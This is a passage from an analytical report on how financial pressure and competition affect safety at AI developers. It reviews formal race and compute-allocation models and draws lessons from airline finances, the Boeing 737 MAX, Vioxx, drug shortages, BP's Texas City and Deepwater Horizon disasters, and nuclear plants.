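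Several assumptions can reverse parts of the result. When skill matters much more than cutting corners (a high μ), teams stay safe even with strong rivalry. Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and having more opponents makes a weak team less likely to win.

Learning about capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% whether each team learns only its own capability or both learn each other's. But the analysis by Armstrong and colleagues assumes a race with a single end point, while frontier developers sell one AI model after another. A developer that releases a bad AI model can lose customers before the race is over, which gives it a reason for caution that the analysis leaves out.

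### Dividing compute between customers, research and safety

Frontier developers must divide limited compute among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled this choice for three competing developers. Each puts a fixed 5% of its compute into safety research, decides how much to use for capability research, and serves customers with the rest. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

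Each developer tries to maximise

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

Here e is the usual mathematical constant. The first term is the chance that no developer causes a catastrophe, where H is the total danger that builds up over the period. The second term reduces the value of success the longer it takes, where T is the number of months and r is the monthly discount rate. In the brackets, Π is a prize for commercial leadership, p is the developer's chance of winning it, and B is what the developer would be worth without it.

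Slowing down gives safety research more time to reduce the danger, but it costs the developer some of its chance at the prize. Gan shows that a developer will accept another month's delay only if it reduces H by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If a common rule slowed them all down together, none would lose ground to a rival, and a reduction of 0.25% would be enough.

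In Gan's main scenario, racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that developers would spend half their compute on research. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. It is more useful for comparing the causes of the race. Rivalry accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the 8.3% threshold.

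A shortage of money would raise r, because a developer that may run out of cash values early success more highly. If r rose to 2% a month for all three, the threshold would go up to 13.5%, and they would refuse many delays they would have accepted before.

But Gan leaves revenue from customers out of the payoff. A developer short of money cares a great deal about that revenue, so including it could reverse the result. In Gan's starting split, customers get 45% of compute, capability research 50% and safety 5%. If a developer ended all its safety research, it could serve customers with only a ninth more compute. Moving a fifth of its capability research compute to customers would add twice as much, and its models would improve more slowly because progress depends on compute. So a developer that needs much more revenue from its existing chips has to cut capability research, even if it also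 cuts safety. That would mean giving up future products, which a developer that depends on investors' hopes of growth may not dare to do.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same split to ask whether a developer that wants to do more safety research should take the compute from customers or from capability research. Only the second option slows capability progress. The paper concludes that the compute should come from customers if they will get a large enough share once capability research is finished, and that otherwise some should come from capability research too. A developer with bills due next month would find it harder to take compute from customers, since they pay for it now.

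More safety research may also encourage developers to go faster. When Gan raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, the developers increased capability research from 50% of compute to 75%. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, but it would have fallen further if capability research had stayed at 50%.

The case for slowing down depends on safety researchers learning something useful in the extra time. If they learn nothing, delay only means living with dangerous models for longer, and in Gan's model even a common rule would not slow developers down. Publishing every discovery immediately would also end the race, because nobody could get ahead. Restraint by a single developer helps less. If one cut its capability research almost to nothing, its two rivals would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%.

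### When customers pay for safer models

A business that uses an AI model may lose money when the model makes a mistake, so it should be willing to pay more for a safer one. A developer short of money would have a reason to improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer selling to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. In this setup, both the developer and the businesses can pay for extra safety training.

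In Tsoy's model, the cost of accidents for each unit a business sells is

b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of safety data the developer uses and k is the amount the business adds. The developer's data are less well suited to each business's task, and ρ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how well they carry over. The number b sets how costly accidents are, and β sets how quickly extra data reduce them.

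Each business has a target level of safety, k*:

k* = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

A is how strongly higher costs reduce its profit, and λ is the price of its data. If the developer's contribution falls short of the target, the business makes up the difference. Extra work by the developer then saves the business money but doesn't make the final product safer until the developer's contribution alone passes the target.

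The developer recovers its spending through the fees it negotiates, but it keeps only part of the benefit. If customers pay by subscription and still do some of their own safety training, the developer uses

n = (m × φ × ρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

where m is the number of businesses, φ is the developer's share of the gains from the deal, and λₚ is the price it pays for safety data. The amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit has the same formula without φ. If ρ and φ are both 0.5, the developer uses only a quarter of that amount. The businesses would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately.

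Tsoy doesn't model a shortage of money, but one is easy to add. The developer pays for data now and collects fees later. If a dollar today were worth two dollars of later fees to a developer short of cash, the data would in effect cost it twice as much. With ρ at 0.5, it would again cut the amount of data to a quarter. So a cash shortage can reduce safety spending even when customers are willing to pay for safety. Having more customers has the opposite effect, because one improvement to the model benefits all of them.

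Competing businesses usually spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because each bears the cost of its own accidents and wants that cost to be lower than its rivals'. Competition has a worse effect in the race models, where a developer racing for a prize puts much of the danger on everyone else.

The developer may still leave the work to its customers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a weak rule can encourage this. In their model, a developer builds a general AI system, a specialist business adapts it, and the two share the revenue. Suppose each unit of safety brings in 4, which they split equally, and each company pays the square of the amount it adds. Without a rule, each adds 1, for a total of 2, and the developer makes a profit of 3. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to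 reach 1.6, the developer can add nothing, let the specialist reach 1.6 alone, and make 3.2. Safety then falls from 2 to 1.6. Laufer and colleagues found that suitable rules for both companies can prevent this drop. Tsoy's model doesn't produce the effect, which Tsoy attributes to treating costs, competition and bargaining differently.

Customers pay to avoid only the harms that would affect them. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't give wrong legal advice about cancelled bookings, but it has little reason to pay to make the same model less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks for a related reason: it covers smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. A developer that needs revenue could therefore make its models more reliable for business customers while spending less on tests for dangerous capabilities.

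## Airlines and aircraft makers under financial pressure

Passengers can't see how well an airline maintains its aircraft, so an airline short of money can cut maintenance without losing customers at once. Users of an AI model likewise can't see how well its developer tested it. Airlines publish accounts, and US investigators have recorded their accidents for decades, so economists can check whether airlines that lose money have more accidents. Most find that financially weak airlines are slightly less safe, though a few find no effect.

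### Profits and accidents

In a 1986 paper, Devra Golbe compared the profits and accidents of 11 large US airlines from 1963 to 1970 and found no relationship. In some cases, higher profits went with more accidents, according to *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty* (Groff, 2008), a staff report for the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US crashes. Eleven airlines over eight years give only 88 yearly records, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

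Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose measured financial health by operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue, and compared it with accidents in the following year. The study counted an event as an accident if it caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had 7.4% fewer accidents per flight. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

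This result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It became larger and more certain when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it probably isn't explained by some airlines having good managers who both make money and avoid accidents. The main weakness is that operating margin can be a misleading measure of financial health, because an airline that skimps on maintenance reports higher profits until something breaks.

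All of these tests are weak because accidents are rare. Suppose a group of profitable airlines really does have 7.4% fewer accidents than an equally busy group of unprofitable ones. Each group would need about 1,400 accidents before the gap was twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out luck. Rose's whole sample contains about 980 accidents in 30 years, about 120 of them fatal. Rose's method uses the data more efficiently than this simple comparison, but it still could not separate the effects for different kinds of airline with much confidence.

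Rose therefore also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident and were nearly 30 times as common. Among the smaller airlines in the sample, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, and among medium-sized ones with 2% to 3% fewer. Among the largest airlines, the more profitable ones reported more incidents. However, airlines have some choice about what they report, and a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one.

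In the accident figures, money also seemed to matter more at small airlines, and had no clear effect at large ones. Rose thought that large airlines might find it easier to raise money, or that inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US safety regulator, might leave them less freedom to cut safety. Groff adds that closer inspection of failing airlines will weaken the statistical link between money and accidents, and that preventing such a link is arguably a central purpose of inspection. The lack of a clear effect at large airlines may therefore mean that regulation works, in which case we can learn little from it about how large companies behave in an industry without inspectors.

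Canadian airlines provide some evidence that debt is harmful mainly when a company is already weak. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, measured finances by the ratio of debt to shareholders' money and safety by the number of accidents. They found that debt mainly made managers invest more efficiently at healthy carriers, but mainly tempted them to take risks at troubled ones. They also found, according to Groff, that carriers that spent more on maintenance per departure had fewer accidents. Dividing the carriers by financial health leaves fewer accidents in each group, so the contrast between the groups is less certain than a result for all carriers would be.

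Credit ratings reflect a company's financial prospects, whereas profits describe the past year. Noronha and Singal (2004), in *Financial health and airline safety*, found that a bond rating one full letter grade higher was associated with a 10% lower probability of an accident or incident. But they compared different airlines, so good management could explain both the rating and the safety record. Their result is also hard to reconcile with Rose's finding of no clear effect at large airlines, because only the largest airlines issue bonds.

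Peter Madsen offered an explanation for the conflicting results. He studied 133 US airlines, which had 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007, and found that the risk was highest when an airline was very close to its profit target. For every 10% that an airline's performance differed from its target, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely, according to BYU, Madsen's university. The same pattern appeared in 5,829 incidents. A linear analysis of profits and accidents could therefore show a rise, a fall or no relationship, depending on which airlines it covers. Madsen inferred most of the targets from airlines' recent performance, so they may differ from managers' actual targets. If the explanation is right, though, an AI developer about to narrowly miss a revenue forecast may be more dangerous than one that has missed it by a wide margin.

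More recent work mostly agrees with Rose. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, which covers 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016, reports fewer accidents at profitable airlines. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance*, used monthly figures for the whole US industry and found more accidents and incidents when fuel prices, interest rates or stock-market volatility rose. Using safety violations as a proxy for managers' decisions and online staff reviews as a proxy for employee stress, Stamolampros found that managers' decisions explained this better. However, industry-wide figures can't show whether the airlines under most pressure had the extra accidents. By contrast, *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* reports that profitability alone did not cause accidents, though it found some evidence of an effect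 after accounting for the share of seats filled.

### Lost bags and late flights

Lost bags are far more common than crashes, so they provide much better statistics. In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, Phillips and Sertsios (2011) studied lost or delayed bags and late flights at 21 US airlines between 1997 and 2008. They used share prices and debts to estimate each airline's chance of going bankrupt in the next quarter.

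| | Healthy airline | 60% chance of bankruptcy | In bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled bags per 1,000 passengers | 5.8 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Average delay of late flights | 52 minutes | 65 minutes | 43 minutes |

Airlines' service got worse as they approached bankruptcy and recovered once they entered it. In US bankruptcy, an airline can keep flying and stop paying most of its lenders while it renegotiates its debts. The lenders may soon own the company, and the managers have to convince a judge that it has a future, so both have reason to care about customers again. Before bankruptcy, managers trying to survive the next few months have much less reason to. If AI developers behave like airlines, the time to worry is while a company is still trying to avoid bankruptcy.

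The size of these effects depends heavily on the method. Poor service can push an airline towards bankruptcy, so Phillips and Sertsios used the kinds of assets each airline owned to isolate the effect of its finances. Without that step, the effect of distress on service was smaller and not statistically significant. The bankruptcy result also rests on only eight bankrupt airlines. Baggage handling is a poor guide to safety in one respect, because the FAA does not inspect it the way it inspects maintenance, which leaves airlines freer to cut it.

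### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a rival, though it was not short of money. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul aircraft with more fuel-efficient engines. American Airlines, which had long bought from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft the following July. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks of that order it decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, which was quicker and cheaper.

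The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. In some manoeuvres this tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the tail. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far each time it activated. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

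Boeing also wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, with no simulator training. This would save airlines money, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed playing down MCAS because presenting it as a new function might require more certification work and training. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA staff responsible for training did not know how powerful MCAS had become.

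On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta set off MCAS repeatedly, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. Boeing told airlines how to respond and began work on a software fix, while the aircraft stayed in service. The FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 another false reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

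The inquiries reached different conclusions about the role of money, partly because they had different purposes. Indonesia's crash investigators listed nine contributing factors, none of them financial. These included the single sensor, the missing guidance for pilots and a badly calibrated replacement part. An international panel of aviation regulators reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who checked the design on the FAA's behalf. In 2021 US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS, and said its employees had chosen profit over candour.

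In its 2020 report, the House of Representatives' transport committee went furthest, blaming financial pressure to compete with Airbus for Boeing's efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule. Managers had put a countdown clock in a conference room and cut thousands of hours from planned testing and simulator work. According to an engineer's complaint, they had also rejected a backup airspeed system because of its cost and the extra training it might require. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did checks for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. The committee had access to many internal documents, but its majority-party staff wrote the report, and it could not show that Boeing would have designed MCAS differently if it had been less hurried.

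Boeing could have afforded to be more careful. It made a profit of $10.5 billion in 2018 and spent $9 billion on share buybacks. Southwest's first order was for 150 737 MAXs, so the promised discount would have cost Boeing $150 million, less than 2% of that year's buybacks. Boeing hurried because it feared losing sales to Airbus and its managers had to satisfy shareholders. The MAX is therefore good evidence that competition can weaken safety at a rich company, but it reveals little about the effects of a cash shortage. Google or a well-funded Anthropic could make the same mistakes.

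### What kept failing airlines safe

Most US airlines that went bankrupt kept flying without a major crash. One reason is that an airline needs two separate approvals before it can carry passengers, as Groff explains. The Department of Transportation checks its managers and finances, including whether a new airline has enough money to cover its start-up costs and a quarter of its first year's operating costs. The FAA checks that it can operate safely. Both approvals continue to depend on the airline's conduct, and officials can restrict or withdraw them. AI developers have no equivalent financial test, and in most places they can release a model without outside approval.

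FAA inspectors keep checking an airline after it is approved. Since 2006 their guidance has included a system for scoring financial trouble, based on signs such as postponing training, selling spare parts or losing suppliers. If the score is bad enough, inspectors must begin a formal review of the risks. Similar signs at an AI developer might be the loss of safety staff or the sale of reserved compute, but no inspector is assigned to look for them. Outside researchers do test some models before release, mostly because developers invite them.

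Inspectors can also miss plain warnings. In December 2005 a wing came off a Chalk's Ocean Airways seaplane near Miami, and all 20 people on board died. The airline had not properly repaired cracks in the wing. A transport official had told the FAA's inspector that the airline was cancelling flights for maintenance, but the FAA did not change its inspections. Earlier that year government auditors had found that one airline's bankruptcy took six months to appear in the inspectors' database. The FAA once tried to keep a list of distressed airlines but gave up because it could not defend its ratings. Regulators of AI developers would probably have the same difficulty.

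Enforcement seems to matter in other countries too. In *Flying safe*, Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker compared airlines in 70 countries and found better safety records where regulation was stricter and law enforcement stronger, after allowing for the airlines' finances. Such countries are also richer and have better airports, so regulation may not explain the whole difference.

The aviation industry also learns from mistakes that hurt nobody. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential scheme where pilots, mechanics and controllers can report near misses, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. People are more willing to use the scheme because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. California and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents, but AI has no confidential scheme on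 the scale of NASA's. An AI engineer who sees a colleague shorten a test usually has to report it to their employer, a regulator or a journalist.

The last protection is liability insurance, which a US airline must carry before it can fly, so victims can get compensation even if the airline is bankrupt. This partly solves the problem of limited liability, but it does less to make airlines careful, because insurers have tended to base premiums on the whole industry's record. Share prices don't give airlines much reason to be careful either. Stamolampros cites a 1988 study by Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman, which found that a crash reduced an airline's market value by about 1% on average. An airline that cared only about its share price would therefore spend far too little on safety, which is why inspection matters so much. AI developers can face lawsuits, but they don't generally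 have to insure against the harm their models might do to strangers, and a victim may struggle to prove that a particular model caused the harm.

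## Drug makers and energy companies under financial pressure

The harm from a drug can take years to appear and may look like ordinary illness, so a drug maker can earn a lot from an unsafe product before anyone notices. A plane crash, by contrast, makes the news within hours, and investigators usually find the cause. Accidents at refineries and oil wells are also sudden, but the neglect that led to them may have built up for a decade.

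### Where the pressure on drug makers comes from

A patent makes a company the only seller of its drug, usually for 20 years from the date it applied. Testing often takes up ten or more of those years. Once the patent expires, other companies can sell copies (generics), and the original maker may lose most of its sales within a year or two. The company knows the expiry date long in advance, much as an AI developer knows when its compute bills are due, and it needs new drugs to replace the income.

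A delayed launch costs a drug maker sales because the patent keeps running. For a drug that sells $2.5 billion a year, another year of testing means about $2.5 billion in lost sales. The company also loses market share if a rival launches first and doctors get used to prescribing the rival's drug.

Several companies sell the same generic drug, so they compete on price and earn little on each dose. They can't charge more for drugs made in a better factory, so they are tempted to spend less on their factories.

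### Vioxx

Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, a few months after the rival drug Celebrex went on sale. Patents on several of Merck's best-selling drugs were due to expire in 2000 and 2001. Merck made a profit of $6.8 billion in 2000, but it needed new products to keep growing.

Vioxx relieved pain with less damage to the stomach than older painkillers. By 1998 Merck had some reason to worry about the heart, because research it had funded suggested that drugs of this kind reduce a substance that helps to prevent blood clots. Stronger evidence came later:

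- In March 2000 Merck got the results of a trial with about 8,000 arthritis patients. Those on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, an older painkiller, but 20 heart attacks against 4. The journal article on the trial counted only 17 of the 20.
- In September 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned Merck that its promotion of Vioxx played down the heart attacks.
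- In April 2002 Merck added the findings to the drug's label.
- In September 2004 a trial with 2,586 patients compared Vioxx with a dummy pill. There were 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients on Vioxx and 26 among the others. Merck withdrew the drug.

Merck had argued in 2000 that patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen because naproxen prevented them, rather than because Vioxx caused them. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four-fifths of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Chance could explain part of it, since there were so few heart attacks. A trial designed to measure heart risk would have settled the question. Merck considered one but did not carry it out. The 2004 trial tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel.

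Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the trials and concluded that the danger was clear by the end of 2000, when patients on Vioxx had 2.3 times the heart attack risk of other patients. Much of that evidence came from the naproxen trial, so the pooled result doesn't fully rebut Merck's argument.

Doctors could not have spotted the problem by watching their own patients. At the rates found in the 2004 trial, a doctor with 100 patients on Vioxx would have seen three or four cases over about three years, compared with two among 100 patients not taking it.

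Merck sold roughly $10 billion of Vioxx between the first warning and the withdrawal. It lost about $27 billion of its market value on the day it withdrew the drug, and later paid $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims and $950 million over illegal promotion. These losses came years after the key decisions. Managers who sincerely accepted the naproxen explanation might have acted in the same way, so the record doesn't prove that Merck hid a danger it believed in. But a company that needed the sales had a financial motive to believe that explanation.

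### Approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return the agency aims to review priority drugs within six months and others within ten or twelve. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by their makers for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the most serious kind of warning.

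Companies rarely withdraw a drug, so the first figure is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with any value from 1.3 to about 28. The result could also arise because risky drugs take longer to review, but then the drugs approved after their deadlines should have been the most dangerous, and those drugs were in the comparison group.

Carpenter and other colleagues published a follow-up in 2012. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute it in *Time Enough for Safety*. They found clear errors in its data and argue that it left out other obvious explanations. The link between deadlines and safety problems is therefore plausible but unsettled.

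These studies measure pressure on the regulator, not on the companies. The two are connected, because companies paid for faster reviews to start selling sooner. A law that gave an agency 30 days to examine an AI model could similarly put the agency under the developer's time pressure. But more time doesn't always help. The FDA approved Vioxx within its six-month deadline, and the results of the naproxen trial came ten months later.

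### Cheap injectable drugs

In 2011 the FDA reported shortages of 251 drugs. Woodcock and Wosinska, who worked at the FDA, report that about 73% of these were sterile injectables, including cancer drugs and anaesthetics. In *Economic and Technological Drivers of Generic Sterile Injectable Drug Shortages* (2013), they argue that the main problem is that buyers can't see or reward quality.

Suppose a hospital can buy a vial of the same drug for $1.00 from one company or $1.10 from another. The second company spends the extra ten cents on newer equipment, but the hospital can't see that and buys the cheaper vial. Both companies then have a reason to put off repairs. Eventually one of them finds bacteria or bits of metal in its product and stops production. Few other factories can make the drug, so hospitals run out.

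This also makes the regulator's job harder. If the FDA closes a substandard factory, patients may go without treatment, so it sometimes lets the factory keep operating. Woodcock and Wosinska warn that this flexibility may encourage companies to take more risks with quality.

Yurukoglu studied what happened after Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, reduced its payments for these drugs. Shortages were less likely when profit margins were higher. This fits the argument, but higher margins may have prevented shortages by attracting more manufacturers or paying for spare capacity, rather than by improving maintenance. Of the drug industry cases, this is the closest to a real lack of money, because generic makers have little profit to spare.

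As a remedy, Woodcock and Wosinska suggested that the FDA publish measures of manufacturing quality, similar to the grades restaurants get, according to GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs*. Buyers would then decide how much they were willing to pay for drugs from a better factory.

### The Texas City refinery

BP acquired the Texas City refinery, the third largest in the US, when it merged with Amoco in 1999. On 23 March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), which investigates chemical accidents, blamed cost-cutting by Amoco and then BP, among other failures.

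Workers were restarting part of the refinery after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without draining any. When the liquid had reached 158 feet, one gauge showed it below nine feet and falling. A high-level alarm also failed. The liquid overflowed into a drum that released it into the open air, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some of them only 121 feet from the drum.

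The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traced several of these failures to efforts to save money. The refinery's owners cut maintenance spending by 41% between 1992 and 1999, and capital spending by 84% between 1992 and 2000. After the merger, BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by another 25%. Texas City came close to that target and reduced the number of control-room operators in the area from two to one. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour safely, but managers chose a cheaper option. The board concluded that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. Managers also knew before the restart that the gauge was faulty, but nobody repaired it.

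BP was warned about the refinery before the explosion. An internal study in 2002 linked the refinery's poor state to a decade of reduced maintenance. BP raised maintenance spending by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase was spent on breakdowns. It then asked for another 25% cut for 2005, and the refinery's manager got less than half of that cut reversed. A safety plan dated 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery in the next 12 to 18 months.

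The refinery made more than $1 billion in 2004, its best profit ever. But BP judged its managers on costs and on minor injuries, such as falls, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. In 2003 the refinery stopped counting unfinished work on major hazards in its bonus formula, and the completion rate for that work fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. Consultants who surveyed the staff heard that managers found it easier to save on maintenance because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch".

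EHS Today's *CSB* reports that BP denied budget decisions were a root cause. Its other refineries had received the same order to cut costs and had no comparable disaster, although the head of one thought the cut was unsafe and refused to make it in full. However, an independent panel found serious safety weaknesses at all five of BP's US refineries, so the others may have been lucky. The board's case is convincing because it links the cuts to specific equipment that failed.

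Inspectors did not stop any of this. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, had called a similar drum unsafe but dropped the complaint in a settlement. AP's *OSHA at fault in fatal blast at BP refinery, report says* reports that the board criticized OSHA for inspecting too rarely and not carefully enough. After the explosion OSHA found 301 serious violations and fined BP $21 million, about 2% of the refinery's profit in 2004. The board also wanted OSHA to make companies review the safety effects of budget cuts. OSHA had still not done so in 2025, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*.

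### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. According to Rowell's *Time after time, BP made decisions that increased the risk* (2010), BP was leasing the rig for about $500,000 a day, so every delay was expensive. A presidential commission concluded that the companies involved could have prevented the disaster (Morrison, *Blame to go around*).

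The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling listed nine decisions that made the blowout more likely. Each decision had a safer alternative, and seven of the decisions saved time. For example, BP skipped a test of the cement meant to seal the well. Its contractor Halliburton had not waited for the results of a test of whether the cement mixture was stable.

The commission could not say whether anyone knowingly accepted more risk to save money. It found that BP's team had no formal way to check that a quicker option was equally safe. The list also includes only decisions that increased the risk, and leaves out any occasions when the companies spent extra time to be careful, so it can't show how strongly cost influenced their choices overall.

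The disaster cost BP more than $60 billion. An extra half-day on the rig would have cost about $250,000, so a half-day check was worth paying for if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by more than about one in 240,000. BP was large enough to pay for the damage, so limited liability doesn't explain why it skipped these checks. More likely, its staff could see how many days they were saving, but nobody added up the small extra risks.

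People on shore made seven of the nine decisions, and only seven of the 126 people aboard worked for BP, according to MIT Sloan (2024). The regulator did not require a pressure test of the well before the crew left it, although misreading that test contributed to the blowout. It also let BP plan a cement plug 3,300 feet below the seabed, when its rules normally allowed no more than 1,000.

### Nuclear plants that had to make a profit

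Around 2000, electricity companies sold about half of all commercial US reactors to independent producers. Regulators had set the old owners' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept the profit, so many people feared that they would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others, and found that safety improved after the sales.

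Hausman reports fewer unplanned shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the reactors' electricity output also rose by about 10 percentage points.

Hausman attributes this to the revenue that owners lose when a reactor is idle. Fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power, so the owner still pays most of the costs when the reactor is off. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $50 a megawatt-hour takes in $1.2 million a day. A fault that stops it for a month costs the owner about $36 million in sales, on top of the repairs. Good maintenance therefore protected both safety and revenue. Under the old pricing, owners had less to lose from a shutdown because customers covered much of the cost.

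The improvement may have been small. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected problems in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant once 2008 and 2009 were excluded. The evidence that safety didn't get worse is stronger than the evidence that it improved.

Neither analysis could measure the risk of a meltdown. Unplanned shutdowns are a safety problem that costs the owner money, so we would expect a profit-seeking owner to reduce them. The same motive can work against safety when an inspection requires a shutdown. In 2001 the US nuclear regulator wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks. The owner argued for more time, and the regulator let the plant run until February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten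 through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick. The plant stayed shut for two years.

Hausman says the result depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants. It might also not hold for a plant that is about to close permanently, because an owner who expects no future profits has little reason to pay for repairs.

### When financial pressure harms safety

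Financial pressure did the most damage where inspection was weak and the harm was delayed, hard to trace or borne by others. The table compares the cases.

| | Was the harm delayed? | Was it hard to trace? | Who bore most of it? | Was inspection weak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | Yes, by years | Yes | Patients | Partly; the label changed after two years |
| Generic injectables | Yes, as factories aged | Partly | Patients and hospitals | Yes, because closures cause shortages |
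| Texas City | Yes, by up to a decade | No | Contractors | Yes |
| Deepwater Horizon | No | No | Contractors and the Gulf coast, then BP | Yes |
| Ordinary reactor faults | No | No | The owner | No |

Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since some are famous because they ended in disaster. Merck and BP were rich, so their cases show the effects of targets and competition more than of a cash shortage. But the pattern also fits the airlines, where close inspection seems to have limited the damage from weak finances.

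An AI developer starts earning money from a model soon after releasing it, but the worst misuse may come much later. By then, the managers who shortened the tests may have moved on, as managers did at Texas City.

Tracing harm to an AI model could be as hard as tracing a heart attack to Vioxx. Someone planning an attack might use several models and ordinary web searches, and investigators might never learn which of them contributed most. Records of what people asked a model would help. A developer that runs its own model can keep them, but nobody keeps them centrally when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

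Courts could make a developer pay for harm to strangers, but Deepwater Horizon suggests that this isn't enough if the staff who decide on a release are judged on launch dates and revenue. Their targets would also have to include the risks, as BP's bonus formula once included unfinished safety work.

Inspectors with the power to stop sales could give AI developers a financial reason to keep their models safe, as inspection helped to do for reactor operators. OpenAI took in about $110 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a one-week suspension would cost it about $760 million. Developers would have to believe the threat, though, and a government that relied on a model for its own work might be as reluctant to suspend it as the FDA is to close the only factory that makes a cancer drug.

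## Advertising, engagement and other ways to earn more from the same models

A new model takes months to develop, so a developer that needs money soon has to earn more from the models it already has. It can show adverts, allow content it used to refuse, cut prices to attract customers or sell more to businesses. Each of these gives it a reason to train its models to behave differently.

### What each source of income rewards

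A subscriber pays the same amount each month however much they use the model. Suppose a plan costs $8 a month and each answer costs the developer one cent. The developer keeps $7 from a subscriber who asks 100 questions that month and loses $2 on one who asks 1,000. The developer therefore wants subscribers to come back often enough to renew, but it doesn't gain from very long conversations.

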